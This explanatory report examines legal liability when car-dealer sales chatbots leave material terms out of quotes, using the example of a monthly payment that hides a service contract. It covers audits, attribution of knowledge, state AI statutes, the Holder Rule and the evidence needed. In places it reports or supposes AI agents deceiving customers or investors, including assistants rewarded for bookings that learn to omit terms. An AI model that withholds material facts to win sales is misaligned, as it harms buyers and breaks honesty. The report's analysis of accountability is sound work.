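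The human results are less encouraging about how well customers protect themselves. Fewer than a quarter of the people in the book experiment noticed ordinary steering, whereas even the trusting simulated customers in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* caught about a third of false claims. The tasks differ, since the readers had only the assistant's opinions to go on and no written policy to check. The benchmark paper also warns against treating its figures as estimates of human behaviour.

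### Audits of working chatbots

Jiang and colleagues note that more than 10,000 websites use third-party chatbot software, but recent audits of this software have looked mainly at security and misuse. No known audit has checked a dealer's, bank's or airline's chatbot for missing terms, though one may exist.

The closest study to this topic is Which?'s *Major retailers’ online chat functions give dodgy faulty goods advice*. In March and April 2023, the British consumer group asked seven retailers' chat services about faulty electrical goods. British buyers can reject a faulty product within 30 days and get a refund. Agents at John Lewis and Argos didn't mention that right when asked about a washer-dryer less than 30 days old and a cooker hood, respectively. AO's chatbot never let customers say how soon the fault had appeared, so it could not identify those who had the right, and it told them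 to contact the manufacturer.

Which? reported that AO strongly disputed the findings and called the investigation "narrow". The test was small, with at least five contacts for most of the retailers whose human staff the researchers reached. Those staff made most of the omissions, so the study can't show that chatbots leave out more than people do. It also took place before many shops had assistants built on language models.

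Which? has since put 40 questions to six general AI tools, including ChatGPT and Gemini. It criticised Gemini partly for failing to suggest legal advice before a small-claims case against a builder. The test is a useful model for grading what an answer leaves out, but none of the six tools was working for a seller.

Auditing a seller's own assistant is harder. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that a model's test scores may not predict how it behaves in a live chatbot, so an auditor has to question the live assistant. A website's terms may forbid automated questioning, even for research. That study's researchers limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the services. An auditor could build a copy of the assistant, but *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) advises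 checking by hand that the copy behaves like the original. An auditor would struggle to make a close copy without the seller's prompt and data.

An auditor also needs to know what the complete answer should have been. Which? could find that in the law on faulty goods, but a mystery shopper who hears "about $432 a month" may have to visit the dealer and ask for the paperwork to discover the service contract. Compliance with California's new rule is much easier to check, because anyone can ask a dealer's chatbot whether a particular car is still available and see whether its first reply includes the price.

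## Who answers for the omission, and how it is proved

A buyer who discovers that "about $432 a month" included a $1,495 service contract could blame the dealer, the vendor, the model maker, or the finance company that bought the loan and now collects the payments, but the law treats these companies very differently.

| Company | Most likely claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Dealer | Deception, under Section 5 or a state UDAP law | Showing that an accurate figure was misleading |
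| Vendor | Supplying the means of deception, or negligence | Showing that it chose the omission, had reason to know of it, or was careless |
| Model maker | Negligence | Its distance from the sale |
| Finance company | Whatever claim the buyer has against the dealer | A cap at the amount the buyer has paid |

### What someone at the dealership must have known

The dealer is the easiest target because a deception case doesn't require proof of why the assistant left the contract out. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) restates the federal test, which has no state-of-mind element. The FTC must still show that the assistant's words or silence count as the dealer's, which is simple when the quote appeared in a chat window on the dealer's own website.

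Common-law fraud does depend on state of mind. Someone must have known that the statement was misleading, or not cared whether it was, and meant the buyer to rely on it. Some state consumer laws fall in between, and for these it helps to distinguish knowing a fact from knowing that the assistant omits it. The dealer knows that the $432 includes a service contract, because its finance office added the contract, but may not know that the assistant never mentions it. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act generally requires only knowledge of the fact. Texas requires intent, which is hard to show if nobody at the dealership knew about the omission.

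A company can know things only through people. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that courts therefore hold companies liable for what employees do within the scope of their jobs, and treat the intent of senior officials as the company's own. If a sales manager writes "never mention the service contract" into the system prompt, courts would probably treat the manager's intent as the dealer's. But suppose the prompt is only "get the customer to book", and the model leaves out the contract without being told to. If the finance manager knows about the contract but never reads the chats, and the marketing manager reads the chats but doesn't know what the payment covers, neither knows that the model is omitting it.

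The buyer might ask a court to add the two managers' knowledge together. A federal appeals court allowed this in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a criminal case about a bank that failed to report large cash withdrawals. Another appeals court refused in *Southland Securities v. INSpire* (2004), a securities-fraud case, and looked instead for an individual official who had made, approved or contributed to the statement with the necessary state of mind. A claim based on a reply that no human wrote or approved would probably fail that test.

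Singapore's highest court considered a closer analogy to chatbots in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate without human involvement, and the court had to decide whether one side had known of the other's mistake. The majority examined the programmer's state of mind from the writing of the program until the trades. This made sense because the program was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input. Someone who writes a sales prompt can't predict each reply in that way. A court could still ask what that person expected the assistant to leave out, and what the dealer learned later. If a dealer receives complaints about hidden service contracts in March and changes nothing, it will find it hard to argue that it didn't know about the problem in April.

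*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a founder runs a start-up with AI agents and one of them gives investors glowing forecasts. It is uncertain whether anyone has committed fraud, partly because the agent isn't a legal person and the founder may be hard to hold liable for what it did. Deception law largely avoids this difficulty for a car quote, which is one reason regulators and buyers are likely to prefer it to fraud claims.

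### Software as a tool, an agent or an employee

The industry calls such software an "AI agent", but in law an agent is someone who agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) argues that software can't agree to anything and is therefore a tool. The Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law, likewise treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. Much of agency law also relies on penalties that have no effect on software, such as the lost pay or damages a disloyal human agent may face.

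Treating the assistant as a tool does not excuse the dealer. If anything, the dealer loses the argument, sometimes open to employers, that a salesperson exceeded their authority, because a tool has no authority to exceed. Desai and Riedl explain that nobody could safely deal with an agent if companies could keep the profitable deals their agents made and disown the rest. The same reasoning applies to a dealer that wants its assistant's sales but not responsibility for the quotes. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a court is likely to hold an organisation bound if it configured the system, gave it credentials and presented it as acting for the organisation. The paper's example is a government department, but a dealer does much the same.

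Some lawyers would go further and make a company answer for its assistant as it does for an employee, even if the company was not careless. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021) develops this comparison. The dealer chose the assistant, profits from it and can replace it, so the dealer rather than the shopper should bear the cost of its mistakes. The CMA's guidance also compares assistants to employees.

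English private law seems to reject vicarious liability for AI. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* explains that vicarious liability makes an employer liable for a wrong that another person has committed. Software isn't a person and commits no legal wrong, so an employer can't be vicariously liable for what it does. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that explains how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on AI in July 2026. The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately.

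The two British positions conflict less than they appear to, because the CMA describes duties that consumer law places directly on a business, while the taskforce describes private claims for damages. Even in a private claim, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements as the business's own if the business presents it as speaking for the company. The buyer would then have to prove carelessness, which the taskforce suggests looking for in decisions about design, testing and deployment. For the $432 quote, the careless decision might be launching the assistant without checking what the payments it quoted included. Under an employer-style rule, the buyer would not have to investigate that decision.

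### Rules for contracts that software makes

American law has dealt with contracts made by software for more than 25 years. The federal E-SIGN Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that initiates an action or responds "without review or action by an individual" (text as reproduced by OpenJurist). Under section 7001(h) of the U.S. Code (2011), a contract doesn't lose its legal force merely because such a program helped form it, as long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Whether the action is attributable to that person has to be settled under other law.

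State law fills part of that gap. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under West Virginia's version, in the code section *Automated transaction*, a program and an individual can form a contract. The official comments to the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) treat the actions of a person's electronic agent as that person's own and describe the program as the person's tool.

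If the dealer's assistant sold a roadside-assistance plan online, the dealer therefore couldn't reject the sale just because no employee had seen it. The rules are less useful when a term is missing, because they help decide whether a contract exists and whom it binds. The buyer with the $432 loan signed papers at the dealer's desk and is complaining about what the assistant didn't mention. The E-SIGN Act leaves other legal duties in place, so giving a quote electronically doesn't protect the dealer from a deception claim.

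### What Utah and California prohibit

A provision Utah enacted in 2024, now in the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), bars a company from defending itself by arguing that generative AI "made the violative statement", carried out the unlawful act or furthered the violation. The last two categories probably cover an omission, even though it isn't a statement.

The provision applies only to statutes that the state's Division of Consumer Protection administers and enforces, so it doesn't affect an ordinary negligence claim. Its definition of generative AI requires "non-scripted outputs", which excludes a chatbot with preset replies, though a seller could hardly blame the chatbot for those replies. If one of the division's statutes requires proof that the seller acted knowingly, the state must still prove it. The 2024 act gave buyers no right to sue under it, as Mondaq's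 *Utah Enacts AI-Focused Consumer Protection Bill* notes, but the current chapter preserves their rights under other laws. Utah also has a safe harbour for chatbots that disclose throughout a conversation that they are AI, but it protects the seller only from claims about that disclosure, not from claims about a hidden service contract.

California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, so it covers the dealer, the vendor and the model maker. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) emphasised chatbots that had coaxed children into self-harm, but the law isn't limited to such cases. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had used this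 argument successfully, and cited Air Canada's chatbot case as an attempt.

TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system worked. A September 2025 amendment addressed this concern. The enacted text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still allows other affirmative defences and evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The dealer's arguments about the $432 quote would probably fare as follows.

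| What the dealer argues | Does AB 316 prohibit it? |
|---|---|
| "The chatbot left out the service contract by itself." | Yes |
| "Nobody could have foreseen that it would." | No |
| "The vendor set up the payment calculator wrongly." | No |
| "The buyer read the loan papers and would have signed anyway." | No |

An expert's testimony that language models are unpredictable could support either of the first two arguments, so a judge would have to decide which one the dealer was making. But foreseeability matters mostly in negligence and is not an element of deception, so the exception gives the dealer little help against a deception claim. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) also stressed that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims. In a case about a missing term, AB 316 removes a weak defence but does not make it easier to prove that the omission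 was unlawful.

### The vendor, the model maker and the Rytr decision

Under "means and instrumentalities" liability, a company can violate Section 5 by giving others the means to deceive the public, even if it never deals with the public itself. In 2024 the FTC used this theory against Rytr, whose writing software could produce customer reviews, and Rytr agreed to an order to stop offering that service. The FTC set the order aside on 22 December 2025, according to Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*.

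The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* kept the theory and listed three situations in which it can apply. Each may have a counterpart among sales assistants.

| Situation | What a vendor would have to do |
|---|---|
| A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material | Provide a ready-made message that quotes a payment without mentioning the add-on it includes |
| The product is inherently deceptive | Sell an assistant that has no real use except hiding fees |
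| The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that its customer will use the product to break the law | Agree to a dealer's request to suppress the service contract |

Rytr fitted none of them. The complaint did not allege that the company had written deceptive material, and the software had legitimate uses, such as drafting. Some customers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew or should have known that anyone used them unlawfully, or that they were ever published. The agency repeated an earlier objection by its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, that the theory would also apply to the makers of "pencils, paper, printers, computers". It also rejected the unfairness claim because the complaint neither showed a likely injury to consumers nor weighed the service's benefits.

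A vendor of sales assistants may be easier to hold liable than Rytr, whose customers could publish its drafts elsewhere. The sales vendor may run the live conversation, store the transcripts and adjust the assistant to win more bookings. The transcripts could give it reason to know what shoppers are being told. But a vendor that sees only the chat may not know that $432 includes anything besides the car.

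The Rytr order makes a federal case against a vendor less likely, but it is the FTC's reading of older decisions and does not overrule them. A later FTC can take a different view, and so can state officials under their own laws.

The comparison with pencils suits the model maker better, because it has probably never heard of the dealer or the service contract. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* reports that the UK taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is mostly unlikely to be liable for uses that it could not foresee or that others tested too little, while the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for harm its carelessness causes. An assistant for car dealers is a narrow application. Published tests such as KnownLieBench may gradually weaken the model maker's position, because a company that promotes its model for sales work can't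 easily call a documented tendency unforeseeable.

It is also unclear how to divide responsibility when several systems contribute. One company's model might write the sentence, another's calculator might supply the $432, and a third's filter might approve the reply. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the taskforce left such cases open.

### Indemnities and the limits of product liability

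The companies often agree in advance which of them will bear the loss. Morgan (2026), in *Who pays when AI gets it wrong?*, expects companies in a supply chain to allocate AI risk mainly by contract, through warranties, liability caps and indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses). Such terms can't take away the buyer's claim against the dealer, since the buyer never agreed to them.

A cap on the vendor's liability can leave the dealer to pay most of the loss. Suppose 400 buyers each recover the $1,495 price of a service contract, for a total of $598,000, and the vendor has limited its liability to one year's fees of $24,000. The dealer must pay the other $574,000. An indemnity may also exclude losses caused by the dealer's own data or instructions. The two companies would then argue about whether the omission came from the dealer's prompt, a missing entry in its inventory feed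 or the vendor's default settings.

European product liability law is less promising for buyers than it looks. A revised directive, which EU countries must put into national law this month, makes software producers strictly liable for defects, including those that arise from what a system learns after its release. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that a court can presume a product was defective if the producer withholds technical evidence the court has ordered it to disclose. That presumption would be very useful to someone trying to obtain a system prompt.

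But the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Paying too much for a car is a pure financial loss, and the directive's preamble says that such a loss does not by itself create liability. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability. British law is narrower still, because its strict-liability statute covers tangible goods and probably not standalone software. A European buyer must therefore rely on consumer, credit or contract law against the seller.

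### The finance company and the Holder Rule

An American buyer's most practical claim may be against the finance company, even though it had no connection with the chat. Before 1975, a dishonest seller could sell on credit and transfer the contract to a lender, which could then demand full payment however badly the seller had behaved. The FTC's Holder Rule ended this arrangement. NCLC's *The Holder Rule Is the FTC's Most Effective Tool against Fraud* (2009) explains that the rule requires sellers to put a notice in their credit contracts.

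Under that notice, a buyer can raise against whoever holds the contract any claim or defence that would work against the dealer, even if the finance company didn't know about the quote. A version of the notice also covers loans that a buyer takes directly from a lender the dealer refers customers to. However, the rule creates no new claims, as the FTC pointed out in 2012. A buyer who can't show that the dealer acted unlawfully therefore can't recover from the lender either.

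Ad Law Access's *FTC Advisory Opinion Affirms Broad Consumer Rights Under Holder Rule* (2012) describes how buyers can use the rule to resist a demand for payment and to claim money back. Suppose the buyer discovers the service contract after ten payments, which total $4,321.50. About $315 of that went towards the contract, and about $1,955 of the remaining 62 payments will too. If the buyer has a valid claim for the contract's full cost, they could seek a refund of the $315 from the finance company and refuse to pay the rest as it falls due.

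A refund from the finance company "shall not exceed amounts paid" under the contract. That limit doesn't affect a claim for $315. But if a court awarded the buyer three times the full $2,270, or $6,810, the finance company would have to pay back no more than $4,321.50, and the buyer would have to pursue the dealer for the rest. A deposit or trade-in raises the limit, according to a 1999 letter from FTC staff.

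Legal fees can far exceed damages. In *Pulliam v. HNL Automotive* (2022), a used-car buyer had won about $22,000 in damages and about $170,000 in attorneys' fees. The California Supreme Court held that the Holder Rule's cap on recovery did not limit the fees she could collect from the finance company. The ruling is consistent with the FTC's *Commission Statement on the Holder Rule and Attorneys' Fees and Costs*, which leaves the question to state law. Without such a ruling, few lawyers could afford to take a small case to trial against a lender.

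The Holder Rule has gaps. When a buyer claims that the dealer violated TILA, a separate provision protects a finance company that bought the loan unless the violation is apparent on the face of the disclosure papers. An APR missing from a chat wouldn't be apparent there. UDAP laws in seven states also exempt most lenders, according to Gillis and colleagues. A buyer in one of those states can argue that the claim concerns the dealer's conduct, but the lender will probably rely on the exemption.

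The justification for holding a bank responsible for a conversation it never saw is that the bank can refuse to buy contracts from a dealer whose customers keep complaining, while an individual shopper has no such influence. A bank could also require dealers to compare a sample of chatbot quotes with the contracts they send it.

### Should the seller answer alone?

There is a good case for making only the seller liable. The dealer knows all four facts that the $432 quote left out, sets the price and makes the profit. The buyer knows who the dealer is but may never learn the vendor's name. Having a single defendant keeps a dispute over $2,270 relatively cheap, and the dealer can pass some of the cost to the vendor under their contract. If model makers were liable for every quote, they might respond by preventing their models from discussing prices at all, which would leave shoppers with less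 information.

This argument depends on dealers being able to supervise and bargain with their suppliers. A small dealership can't inspect how a vendor trained its assistant, and probably can't negotiate a higher liability cap. If a vendor's calculator includes a service contract by default at 500 dealerships, one case against the vendor would do more to correct this than 500 cases against the dealerships. Kolt (2026) also doubts that the usual ways of controlling an agent, such as incentives and monitoring, will work well on software that acts very fast and makes decisions people can't interpret.

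That doubt seems only partly justified for missing terms. A dealer doesn't need to understand a model's reasoning to notice that its replies never include the APR, and ordinary software can insert the APR into every quote. The doubt is more justified when the vendor controls the calculator and the dealer sees only the monthly payment.

Sharing liability also creates problems. Each company will blame the others, which AB 316 expressly allows, and the buyer may need an expert to trace the omission through three firms' systems. A workable compromise would make the dealer fully liable to the buyer, and the vendor liable as well if it wrote the misleading default or had reason to know of it. American law is already close to this. It deals least well with a vendor that rewarded its assistant for bookings, never checked what the assistant had learned to leave out, and so can say it neither chose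 nor noticed the omission.

### Proving that something was missing

An omission is harder to prove than a false statement, which the buyer can show to the judge. To prove an omission, the buyer has to reconstruct what the assistant should have written, and most of the records needed for that belong to other people.

| What the evidence has to show | Where to find it | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
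| What the assistant wrote, and what it never wrote | The complete transcript | Dealer or vendor |
| What the $432 included | The signed contract and the calculator's settings | Buyer has the contract; dealer or vendor has the settings |
| Whether the assistant had the missing fact | The inventory feed and the data it retrieved for this reply | Dealer or vendor |
| Why it left the fact out | The system prompt, test results and training records | Dealer, vendor or model maker |

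The first two rows can be enough to win a deception case. The others matter for fraud, for laws that require knowledge, and for deciding which company should pay. A screenshot of the $432 message helps, but the buyer needs the whole conversation because the dealer can respond that the assistant explained the service contract two messages later.

Buyers rarely see a system prompt before they sue, because courts normally order the other side to hand over documents only after a case has begun. By then the vendor may have deleted the chats, perhaps after 30 days, or replaced the model without keeping the old version. Federal courts can penalise a party that fails to preserve electronic evidence once it should expect a lawsuit, but they reserve the most severe penalties for deliberate destruction. The FTC, by contrast, can demand documents before it files a case. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no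 regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* predicts that disputes over AI will depend on evidence and causation, and recommends record-keeping as a safeguard. Good records can also protect an honest dealer, who may otherwise be unable to show that the assistant disclosed the contract.

An assistant's replies vary, and the next shopper to ask about the same car may get a full answer, so one bad quote doesn't prove a practice. In a class action, which decides many buyers' claims in one case, the dealer will argue that every conversation was different. The buyers' lawyers would do better to rely on what the conversations had in common, such as a prompt that prohibited any mention of add-ons or a calculator that always included one. An omission that occurred unpredictably in only some chats is much harder to treat as a single wrong.

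### Small losses and arbitration

Each buyer has at most $2,270 at stake. Many states try to make such claims worthwhile by letting successful buyers recover their legal fees, or by setting minimum or multiple damages. But Gillis and colleagues report that five states don't allow fee awards and two make unsuccessful buyers pay the defendant's fees. They also cite the view that Mississippi's many restrictions have in effect abolished the right to sue.

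Loan and sales contracts may also contain an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private decision-maker and often bars class actions. The U.S. Supreme Court enforced such a clause in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), where a couple objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. Few people would pursue a claim that small individually. In 2002, car dealers persuaded Congress to ban compulsory arbitration in their own contracts with manufacturers.

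Arbitration also limits what the public and the courts can learn, because an arbitrator's decision is usually private and sets no precedent. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care*, which discusses English law, suggests that claims over a chatbot's careless statements may be impractical to litigate without organised strategic cases. Some basic legal questions remain unresolved for the same reason. The Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that an arbitration clause doesn't bind a regulator that never signed it, so public enforcement may be the only realistic way to test many of these omissions in court.

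### Records and test purchases

To reconstruct the $432 quote, an investigator would need the chat along with the time of each message, the version of the model and system prompt, the data the assistant retrieved, the calculator's inputs and the contract the buyer signed. California's two-year rule for dealers covers written messages about specific cars but doesn't clearly extend to prompts or calculator settings. Saving each version of the prompt would cost the vendor very little.

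Test purchases can supply evidence that a single buyer can't. Testers would ask the same assistant about the same car in separate conversations and record which terms it omitted. If an assistant omits the service contract in 5% of its quotes, 20 test chats have about a 64% chance of catching the omission at least once (1 − 0.95^20). It takes 59 chats to raise that chance to 95%. If all 50 replies in a test omit the contract, the true rate is very likely above 94%. These figures assume that the conversations are independent and that nobody changes the system during the test.

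Test chats alone don't show what the payment included, so a regulator would also need to match the dealer's contracts for the same month with the stored chats. For each buyer, the regulator could then compare the payment the assistant quoted with the one in the contract, and check whether the chat mentioned the add-ons that payment covered. If the assistant quoted $432 to 60 buyers, all 60 signed for $432 with a service contract included, and none of the chats mentioned the service contract, the regulator would have strong evidence of a practice even if no statement in the chats was false.
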